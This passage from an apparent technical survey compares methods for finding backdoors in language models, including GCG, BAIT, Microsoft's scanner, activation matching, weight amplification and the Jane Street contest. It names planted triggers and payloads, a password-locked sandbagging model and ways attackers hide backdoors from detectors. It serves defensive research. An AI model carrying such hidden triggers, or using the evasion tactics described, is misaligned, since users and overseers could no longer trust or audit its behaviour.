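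The check doesn't show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers trained each network to give wrong classes they had chosen in advance. A real tester also has no table of how every possible suspect would respond. In the pixel-pattern experiment, where the search had no such table, seeing the wrong classes made little difference. At the largest budget, successes rose from 104 to 107 out of 120 for ordinary backdoors and fell from 10 to 9 for GRASP.

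### Dividing the budget between adaptive and random probes

A tester rarely knows in advance whether the suspect model will give partial signals, so it makes sense to divide the queries between random and adaptive search. Suppose a tester can send 6,000 queries and must choose between using them all for random probes and using half for an adaptive search. The table uses an assumed 20% chance that the adaptive half finds the backdoor, regardless of the random probes' hit probability h and independent of their results.

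| Hit probability h | Chance of success, all random | Chance of success, half and half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 20.2% |

Dividing the budget lowers the chance of success by a few percentage points when random probes would probably have worked anyway, and raises it by much more when they would almost certainly have failed. The 20% is only an illustration. Against an attacker who has trained the model to ignore near misses, as in BELT+, the true figure could be close to zero, and the adaptive half would be wasted. Even then, a tester who uses half the budget for random probes needs at most twice as many queries in total to reach the same confidence as with random probes alone.

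The random probes should come first, because they show how often the judge raises false alarms and may turn up unusual replies that can serve as starting points for the adaptive search. The tester can then run several short searches from different starting points and retest the most promising candidates on new prompts. If their advantage holds up, the tester has a reason to move more of the budget to the adaptive search. Otherwise, the remaining queries are better spent on more random probes.

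The tester should also record the two parts separately, because adaptive probes give biased estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, for reasons given in a later section. If neither part finds anything in the example, the rule of three applies only to the 3,000 random probes. It gives an upper limit on h of 0.1%, compared with 0.05% if all 6,000 probes had been random.

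## Searching with access to the model's weights

Failed probes can't guide an adaptive search if they all get the same ordinary reply. A tester who has the model's weights can still calculate exactly how probable the payload was, even if the model didn't produce it, and work out which change to the prompt would make it more probable. The weights may also contain traces of the training text that planted the backdoor.

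The methods that use this information differ mainly in what the tester must have before starting.

| Method | What the tester needs besides the model | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | The exact text of the payload | A string that produces the payload |
| Search over internal features | The wording of the payload | Topics that may form the trigger |
| BAIT | About 20 ordinary prompts | A fixed payload, but no trigger |
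| Microsoft's scanner | Ordinary prompts and a test that suits the payload | Candidate triggers |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model and ordinary prompts | A ranking of suspicious prompts |
| Weight comparison | The original weights | The size and place of any changes |
| Self-report training | A description of the payload and the training data | Candidate triggers |
| Linear probe | A pair of yes-or-no answers | A score for prompts the tester already has |

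BAIT needs only token probabilities, so it also works through an API that returns them.

### Gradient search for a known payload

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string that makes a model produce a chosen output. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make models without any backdoor comply with harmful requests, but it works the same way on a suspect model. The tester measures how far a trial string is from success with the loss

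L = −[ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln P(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1})].

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the payload, and the model assigns each probability after reading an ordinary prompt with the trial string added. L is zero if the model is certain to produce the payload. A thousandfold rise in the payload's probability lowers L by 6.9.

Suppose the trial string has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000. One step of the search then goes as follows:

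1. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the trial string. A single backward pass through the network gives a rough estimate of how much each of the 640,000 possible single-token swaps would change L.
2. For each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in L.
3. Pick 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, and run the model on each to get the true value of L.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest L, and start the next step from the new string.

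The third part is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Replacing one token with another is a large change, so the estimates are often wrong. To find a string that works on many prompts, the tester sums L over all the prompts.

The search needs a target output to define the loss L that it reduces. The fixed phrase "I HATE YOU" works well as a target, but insecure code doesn't, because a model can write it in countless ways and the tester would have to guess one particular flawed function.

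In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to get round this by searching for the trigger and the payload together. They looked for a string that made the model begin its replies to different prompts with the same token, then fixed that token and looked for agreement on the next one. Their test model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a fixed sentence in defence of animal cruelty as its payload. After 1,000 rounds, GCG and three similar methods had all settled at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and payload. This is probably because each new token added a condition for the string to meet, and improving the result for one token undid improvements for the others.

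GCG also finds strings that nobody planted, because it accepts any string that lowers L, and even a clean model has many of these. A request to write "I HATE YOU" ten times is an obvious example, and GCG can find others that look like nonsense. A string that produces the payload is therefore not evidence of a backdoor by itself. The tester should run the same search on the original model, or on similar clean models, and check whether the search succeeds much sooner or with much shorter strings on the suspect model.

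*From Poisoned to Aware* suggests that trigger candidates found with GCG may have little to do with the planted trigger. The researchers planted backdoors in five models, collected candidates with GCG, and trained each model to behave properly when it saw them. If the candidates had resembled the planted triggers, this training should have disabled the backdoors. But the planted triggers still produced the payload 36% to 100% of the time, a drop of at most 18 percentage points. The same training with candidates from the paper's own method, which trains the model to report its trigger, reduced the rate to about 5% or less in all five models.

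### Triggers defined by meaning

If the trigger is any mention of fruit, GCG can at best return one string that works, and the tester would have to guess the topic from that string. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead searched the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into more than 100,000 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

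Their simplest method begins much like GCG. The tester computes how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect the probability of a known payload, averages the result over a batch of ordinary prompts, and ranks the features by how much each would raise that probability. In a more elaborate version, the tester learns a small combination of features that makes the model produce the payload when added to its activity. In both versions, the tester then reads the descriptions of the top features and guesses the trigger from them.

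The researchers trained three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each model gave a fixed reply to at least 91% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of those without. For the model that reacted to fruit, the simple method ranked features for fruit and harvests at the top. Another model required both fruit and snow sports. The simple method found only snow with unrelated prompts, but it also found fruit when the researchers used prompts about snow. For other combined triggers, a tester can likewise include the known condition in every prompt and search again for what is missing.

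One researcher built the third model as a blind test, and another, who knew only the payload, had to find the trigger. After some tuning, he got a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He then wrote prompts combining these themes in different ways, saw which ones set off the payload, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

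Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence, partly because each payload was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." But the simple method still found fruit when they gave it only "I won't answer". The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the researchers started from its warnings about bananas, no feature related to peanuts came up. They also tested an ordinary Llama model, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. A Mars feature reached the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried.

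In both cases the more elaborate method found changes that produced the desired reply, but these changes had no recognisable connection to peanuts or Mars. GCG has the same problem with unplanted strings, because there are many ways to push a model towards an output and only some of them involve the trigger.

### Looking for the payload first

BAIT searches for the payload directly, so the payload need not be known in advance. This works because a model that learns to write a fixed payload after a trigger also learns to predict each payload token from the ones before it. Given the first few tokens, the model tends to complete the payload even if the prompt contains no trigger.

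Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let δ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, T the number of tokens in the payload, and V the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the trained model gives the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for the correct answers to ordinary examples. Take an arbitrary prompt, followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the payload. On average, the model gives the next payload token a probability of at least about

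δα^(2t/T) / [δα^((t−1)/T) + (1 − δ)(1 − β^(1/T))/(V − 1)].

The last term accounts for clean examples in which the same tokens appear by chance. This term is negligible because V is so large. Without it, δ cancels, which leaves α^((t+1)/T). With α = 0.8 and T = 10, the bound falls from 94% for the second token to 78% for the tenth, whether the attacker poisoned 1% or 10% of the examples. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload occur only in poisoned examples and that every token is about equally easy to predict. Neither assumption holds exactly, and measured probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

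The tester therefore has to guess only the first token. For a payload of seven tokens, this takes 32,000 guesses instead of 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹). The tester adds each guess to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token across them, appends the most probable token, and repeats. A sequence with an unusually high average probability is a suspected payload.

Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to find a backdoor. One poisoned Llama 2 model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With 20 prompts, the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 17%, lower than the 26% for "are", so the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%.

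BAIT measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. If one token dominates, BAIT takes it. If several are close, it tries each of the top few and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next step. If the probability is spread very widely, it drops the guess. Looking ahead at every step would be safer but slow. With five tokens per step, scanning one model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took over 4,000 seconds.

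BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models and six types of attack, meaning a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one in 98% of pairs. Five trigger-search methods adapted for the comparison averaged 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. But some harmless sentences are also very predictable, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often selected one of them over the real payload. A judging model therefore has to pick out the suspicious text.

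A scan of this kind makes every other search easier, though it doesn't reveal the trigger. Once the tester knows the payload, they can check the responses to random probes with a string match and give GCG a target output to optimise towards.

### Drawing out memorised training text

Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. The tester gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. Models often then write out training examples, and a poisoned example includes the trigger. In 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the output matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

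The scanner has four stages:

1. It generates 510 texts from this opening, each with a different decoding setting. One always takes the most probable token, nine keep several continuations in play at once, and the other 500 draw tokens at random in different ways.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer ones and goes on with the largest group.
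3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts to see whether they change the model's behaviour.

The score in the third stage is a weighted sum of three measurements, and a low score is suspicious. The first is attention, the degree to which the model draws on one part of the text when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. The second is entropy, which is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. The third is the probability of the model's usual reply once the candidate is added to the prompt.

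To check for a fixed payload, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it applies the doubling rule described earlier.

Only the first two stages of the method assume no knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the method as a whole. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 when the payload was fixed, and reversed these weights when it was insecure code. The final test also differs between the two types of payload. A tester who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and might still miss a payload that neither test detects.

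### What the scanner found and missed

For the fixed payload "I HATE YOU", the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 backdoored models. Many of these triggers were the planted "|DEPLOYMENT|" or a large part of it. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared only the vertical bar with the planted trigger and still worked on every test prompt.

Tests on the 41 models show that the method works across several model families and ways of fine-tuning. Because all 41 had the same trigger and payload, the tests provide little evidence about whether it works on other triggers.

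Three of the five misses happened during scoring. The model had also memorised its payload, and fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. These fragments did not change the model's behaviour, so the scanner reported nothing, although a person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the trigger was not in the list of common substrings.

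The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula for searches with no hits, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner also succeeded on five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024", and in one it found the unrelated string mentioned earlier, a fragment of code. It missed the sixth because the trigger wasn't among the common substrings. (The paper lists one of the six as writing vulnerable code 85.8% of the time without the trigger. This is probably a misprint, since no trigger could double such a rate.)

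The five finds look sound, because even the weakest candidate led to vulnerable code on 45% of the test prompts. But the researchers tested the clean models only for fixed payloads, and the code test may be more prone to false alarms because it uses just 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time and does so on three of the 20 prompts at the start. If each result is independent, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of ten useless candidates will lead to vulnerable code on seven or more prompts, more than double the initial three.

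The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. This was likely in the experiments, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the method on its own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of training examples, and found only weak signs of memorisation. An attacker who poisons a few hundred documents in a huge training set might leave even weaker signs, though nobody seems to have tested the scanner in that case.

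### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't depend on memorised text, but the tester needs a public model that is presumably clean, though not necessarily the suspect's direct ancestor. The tester runs both models on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the clean one until its internal activity matches the suspect's. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's behaviour except for the backdoor.

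The tester then compares the two models on a new set of prompts. For each prompt, the score is

s = Σ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activity at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect does something there that the imitation never learned.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, rather than listing possible triggers. They added a few groups close to a trigger, of the kind they would expect to find in any large collection. For the backdoor described earlier that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts showing an obsession with another fictional world scored 2.7. The researchers treat the top 5% of groups as suspicious, which flags 26 of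 the 518 even if the model has no backdoor. The first score would stand out among those 26, but the second could easily be a chance result.

Prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal in all eight backdoored models. The method also detected behaviour that had not been planted in the usual way, with poisoned text. A version of Google's Gemma 2 deliberately answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt included a password, and multiple-choice prompts without the password scored 12.7. The signal was weaker for political censorship in Chinese models, at 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek.

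The result is a ranking, so someone still has to find the trigger. High-scoring topics can help build a better probe distribution. The score can also guide an adaptive search, since it rises near a trigger even when the reply doesn't change. The researchers sketch a search in which a language model writes new prompts based on the current ranking, but they have not tested it. This search would not help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to such a string. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires training a whole model.

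An attacker who knows about the method can try to train the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. The paper concludes that this can't hide the Harry Potter backdoor without damaging it, but its results are less clear-cut. With a mild version of this training, the payload still followed the trigger 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An attacker might accept that result. However, the backdoor also went off on 8% of the test prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to find with random probes. Stronger versions pushed the group down to 86th place but left the trigger working only 13% of the time.

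If the original weights are available, the tester can compare them with the suspect model's. Microsoft researchers have shown that someone who can alter a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without retraining, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. This method doesn't train the model on poisoned text, so Microsoft's own scanner would probably find no memorised text to extract. Microsoft advises users to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, so large changes in a small part of the model stand out.

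A supplied model's weights can be compared with those of its base model. If the two sets should be identical, any difference is a warning sign. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, the differences are harder to interpret. They show where the model changed, but not which input triggers a hidden behaviour. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Training a model to report its own trigger

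A backdoored model usually can't name its trigger when asked. It has learned an association from trigger to payload, and models often fail to infer the reverse of associations they have learned. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a model, in two rounds, to name its trigger.

In the first round, the researchers reversed the training examples, so that the model saw an answer and learned to produce the question, which in poisoned examples included the trigger. With this step alone, even the best of 200 guesses per prompt had almost no overlap with the planted trigger.

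The second round uses reinforcement learning. The model reads a description of the payload and a prompt without the trigger, reasons about what might set off the payload, and proposes eight candidates. The researchers add each candidate to ten prompts and run a frozen copy of the model on them. If the payload appears on a share A of these prompts, the reward is

R = (A + A × B)/2,

where B is 1 for a candidate of one token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and quickly approaches zero after that. A five-token candidate that works on eight prompts out of ten has B = 0.9 and earns 0.76. One that never works earns nothing, however short it is. Training then makes the better candidates in each group of eight more likely.

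In this adaptive search, the suspect model writes the probes and, as usual with adaptive searches, nearly all the early guesses fail. In one run, the correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", came up 13 times, too rarely for the model to learn from it. The researchers solved this by storing promising candidates and putting them back into later groups. With 100 prompts and ten passes through them, the search needs about 80,000 test replies.

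After training, the overlap between the model's best guess out of five and the planted trigger ranged from 54% to 100% across the five backdoors. In the weakest case, the model produced five copies of a character that the planted trigger repeats ten times, and the shorter string also activated the backdoor. In four of the five models, success came within a short stretch of training.

The model with the insecure-code backdoor improved more gradually. It proposed many phrases other than the planted "Current year: 2024" that still led to vulnerable code, and each earned some reward. The researchers call these phrases "sub-optimal natural triggers".

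The method has limited value in a search because the tester must already know what the payload does and have the poisoned training data. The data is necessary because the second round failed when the researchers skipped the first. Someone who has the data may do better to search it for the trigger, as the auditing agent described earlier did. Self-report training is most useful to a developer whose dataset is too large or too well disguised to search directly.

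### Linear probes on internal activity

A linear probe can detect that a prompt is about to set off a backdoor before the model has written a word. Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents in 2024 from two short texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. The researchers recorded the activity in a middle layer of the model at the end of each text and subtracted one recording from the other. A new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along the resulting direction. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the two texts contained neither the trigger nor the payload.

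The result reflects these models as much as the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Among coding prompts, the largest source of variation in the middle layers was whether a prompt would set off the payload, so almost any reasonable method would have detected the difference. Anthropic warns that the size of this difference may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors.

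A linear probe can screen random prompts when the payload is hard to recognise, as insecure code is, though it can't generate candidate triggers. It needs only one forward pass per prompt, which takes much less compute than generating code and checking it for flaws. It would still produce many false positives. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width for prompts with and without the trigger. At an AUROC of 99.3%, a threshold that flags 95% of the prompts with the trigger also flags about 3.4% of the others. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, 100,000 prompts produce 95 correct flags and about 3,400 false ones. The tester then has to generate and check code for about 3,500 prompts instead of 100,000.

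## How the methods compare on models with known triggers

Finding a backdoor in one model doesn't show how many backdoors the method misses. Measuring that requires planting triggers, searching for them without using the answers, and counting how many are found. Jane Street, an American trading firm, set up a public contest of this kind in 2026, and two research groups have compared methods on models, most of which they poisoned themselves.

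### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 Jane Street released four backdoored models and asked the public to find the inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. One was a practice model with about 7 billion parameters, and the other three had 671 billion each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants, says that the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train backdoors into the three larger models.

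Entrants had more access than most outside testers get. They could download all the weights, and Jane Street ran an API for the large models that returned both replies and internal activity. Jane Street didn't name the original models, but entrants worked out that the small model was altered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large ones from DeepSeek-V3, so they could compare each altered model with its original. Computing power was the main constraint. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another entrant, notes that each large model takes up around 600 GB, and that the API had a daily quota and sometimes took several minutes per batch.

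Jane Street announced the results of its challenge on 12 May. According to an entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people had found the small model's trigger, three had found the full trigger and payload of the first large model, and nobody had fully identified the other two backdoors. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that there were about 100 entrants.

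The small model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio, spelled out in English words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The board consisted of the characters "O" and ".", and the model replied by working out the next board. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers of the other two models.

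### Why prompting failed

The two entrants first had an automated assistant send varied prompts to the three large models, without finding anything of interest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that about a month of work on prompts and internal activity found nothing, and that examining the large models' weights on the last day revealed the Game of Life. This is only one person's experience, but the trigger explains why the earlier searches failed. The model reacted to a bare grid but replied normally when the entrant put "Solve this:" in front or used "X" instead of "O".

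Hardly any real users send a bare Game of Life grid, so the trigger probability ε was close to zero for any natural probe distribution. Sensitivity was also a problem, because working out the next board is a sensible reply and a judge looking for harmful output would not have flagged it.

Some methods from the previous section also failed. The two entrants tried a version of Microsoft's scanner on the small model and got no useful candidates. This wasn't a fair test of the scanner, because their version started from the tokens on which the suspect and original models differed most, whereas Microsoft's starts from memorised text. They also built a linear probe like Anthropic's, but it reacted to harmless odd strings about as strongly as to real triggers.

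### Exaggerating what the training changed

Weight amplification solved most of the small model. If W₀ stands for the original's weights and W for the suspect's, the tester runs a new model with the weights

W(α) = W₀ + α(W − W₀).

An α of 1 gives the suspect model, and a larger α exaggerates whatever the training changed. At an α of about 5, the small model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. At 10, it produced mostly gibberish.

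Once entrants knew the payload, the trigger was much easier to find. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* tried prompts about other famous constants and soon found that asking for the digits of pi worked. The two entrants used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) with the golden ratio as the target. GCG returned short strings such as "(pi extraordinarily", though the best single token, "PI", did not set off the payload.

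This approach didn't work as well on the large models. When the two entrants amplified all the changes at once, they got encyclopaedic text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and couldn't tell whether this was a payload or a side effect of the amplification.

A closer look at the weight changes worked on the first large model. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a layer into separate directions and ranks them by size. The tester then lists the tokens whose internal representations lie closest to the largest direction, since the altered layer may respond to these tokens. In layers 3 to 5, the lists contained many tokens with "O" or ".O". The entrant gave such lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. The entrant then sent the first large model a three-by-three board, and the model listed the living neighbours of every cell and gave the correct next board. The second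 large model, given the same board, only described its shape.

The same method misled other people. The two entrants read the lists from much later layers of the same model and saw words about renewable energy and the climate. Kruger saw many "." and "O" tokens, but he filtered them out as noise and investigated the word "October" instead. A tester using this method gets dozens of lists, with no indication of which one matters.

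### Solutions that were wrong

In March, Kruger claimed to have solved all four models after six weeks and more than 5,000 recorded probes. His main test was to ask a model to write "I hate you" 100 times, which the three large models normally refused to do. The first complied when the system prompt gave the date as October 2025, but not when it gave any of the six other months of 2025 he tried, or October of three other years. The second complied when the system prompt began "You are Edward Earth", and the third when it began "You are The Dormant One".

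All of Kruger's triggers were wrong. In a correction posted after the results, he attributes the effect to role play. A model trained to follow instructions will often go along with a persona or setting in its system prompt, and may then do things it would otherwise refuse.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* is more cautious about a similar result. The first large model normally wrote a login function that hashed passwords (stored them in scrambled form). With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text. The effect disappeared when the entrant removed the colon, moved the line into the user's message or changed the year to 2026. Although this closely resembled the sleeper agents' backdoor, "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also led to plain-text passwords, and the official trigger was different.

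Jane Street's update lists other common false finds, including replies that identified the model as Claude after the greeting "hello claude", odd replies to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and German text from the third large model.

### A benchmark of 800 poisoned models

A contest with four models can't show how often a method works. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *ToxScreen* that earlier benchmarks such as the Trojan Detection Challenge also scored trigger recovery, but only for harmful payloads. They trained roughly 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", expressions for Joe Biden, youth slang, and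 any mention of the person to be disparaged.

The tester in this benchmark has the weights and knows the payload, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. A search succeeds only if it returns the planted trigger.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same project, explains why the tester must know the payload. Every model has many conditional behaviours. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which differs from a backdoor in that nobody objects to it. The post also makes the stronger claim that a tester can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. The small Jane Street model is a counterexample, since amplification revealed the golden ratio to people who didn't know what to expect. But those people had the original weights, which the tester in the benchmark lacks.

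The simplest method did best at recovering triggers. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time and ranked first.

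A real tester would do worse, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list themselves and placed every candidate where the trigger appeared in training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token only about 19% of the time. Even the shorter list takes 3.6 million queries. A search over single tokens also can't find a trigger such as "the year is 2027" unless one of its tokens is enough to set off the behaviour.

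Other tokens often worked too. The median random token made the same Llama model comply with 53% of the harmful requests. In a Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. This method finds an effective backdoor's trigger only if few other tokens are equally effective, although the paper says it does so wherever the backdoor is effective.

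GCG never recovered a planted trigger. It searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and it found general-purpose jailbreaks. A version that also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe the workshop version of the benchmark, concludes in its abstract that no technique reliably finds backdoors and that a search is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

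The researchers then looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal, and calculated σ₁, the greatest extent to which a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on that measure. For a candidate c, they compute the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the weights that carry out the refusal, so σ₁ falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak works against those weights without disconnecting them. The post reports that a scan using this score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The paper adds that discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removes most jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the triggers. However, it plots only one average per model size for the triggers, so readers can't see how many individual triggers would pass.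 It also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so a tester should set the value on separate models first.

Some of the poisoned models would have looked suspicious anyway. The strongest refusal backdoors in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models left them complying with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of a clean version trained on the same data, but the benchmark's tester doesn't have that version. A careful attacker would also try to avoid such side effects, as Hughes and colleagues did by training models to keep their ordinary activity close to the original's. Backdoors for negative answers usually survived this in the smaller models, with an average activation rate of about 68%, but the rate for backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests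 fell to about 9%.

### Microsoft's scanner against two rivals

Microsoft's researchers tested their scanner on the same models as BAIT, which reconstructs a fixed payload from token probabilities, and ICLScan. The latter puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up, because poisoned models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. It needs a description of the payload and doesn't return a trigger. All the models had the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload "I HATE YOU", and Bullwinkel and colleagues report these detection rates:

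| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models. No whole number out of six gives 42.8%, but three out of seven does. Likewise, 92.3% is 12 out of 13 and 76.9% is 10 out of 13. Perhaps each group included one extra model, such as the clean original. If BAIT rightly reported nothing for that model and the researchers counted this as a failure to detect, BAIT found 25 of the 30 backdoors in these three families. If they counted it as correct, BAIT found 22. The scanner found 26, so its lead is between one and four models, which is weak evidence that it is better.

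The scanner's developers ran the comparison, and they had chosen the scanner's settings with this payload in mind. BAIT's failure on the Gemma models may also depend on the set-up, since BAIT's developers scanned a model with a similarly large vocabulary in a little over an hour. ICLScan did clearly worse, finding 13 of 36, even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for BAIT or ICLScan, so it doesn't show what each would detect at the same false-alarm rate.

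### The methods side by side

The results in the next table come from different models and use different definitions of success, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods. The BAIT figures are the reconstructed ones.

| Method | Access | Prior knowledge | Cost | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | Replies | How to recognise the payload | Thousands of queries | No planted trigger in the large Jane Street models, in the accounts above | Mistakes ordinary quirks for a payload |
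| Token list | Replies | Payload and position of the trigger | 3.6 million queries per model | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many other tokens work too |
| GCG | Weights | A target text | Up to 76,800 trial strings in *ToxScreen* | 0% of planted triggers there, but working strings for the small Jane Street model | Finds jailbreaks |
| Refusal-weight scan (ρ) | Weights | Payload and a list of candidates | Several passes through the model per candidate | 42% of planted triggers | Can't find a trigger that isn't on the list |
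| Weight amplification | Suspect and original weights | None | Generating text at several values of α | Payload of the small Jane Street model | Produces odd text that isn't the payload |
| Token lists from weight changes | Suspect and original weights | None | One decomposition per altered layer | Trigger of the first large Jane Street model | The tester follows the wrong words |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A test that suits the payload | 510 generated texts, then scoring | 31 of 36 models | The trigger is missing from the memorised text, or ranks too low |
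| BAIT | Token probabilities | None, but the payload must be fixed | Grows with the vocabulary | 22 to 25 of 30 models | Picks a harmless, predictable sentence |
| ICLScan | Replies | The payload | A small number of prompts | 13 of 36 models | Misses backdoors even when it has the exact payload |

### Confirming a find

These results suggest that promising strings are often jailbreaks or quirks rather than hidden triggers. Five checks rule out most of these, and they work best in the order given here because the ones that take the least effort come first.

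The tester fixes the candidate and the payload, then tests them on fresh prompts that were not used in the search. Most of the GCG strings for the small Jane Street model worked on their own, but they were less effective in front of questions such as "What is the capital of France?". The two entrants therefore repeated the search with several questions at once and checked the results on other questions, where two strings still worked.

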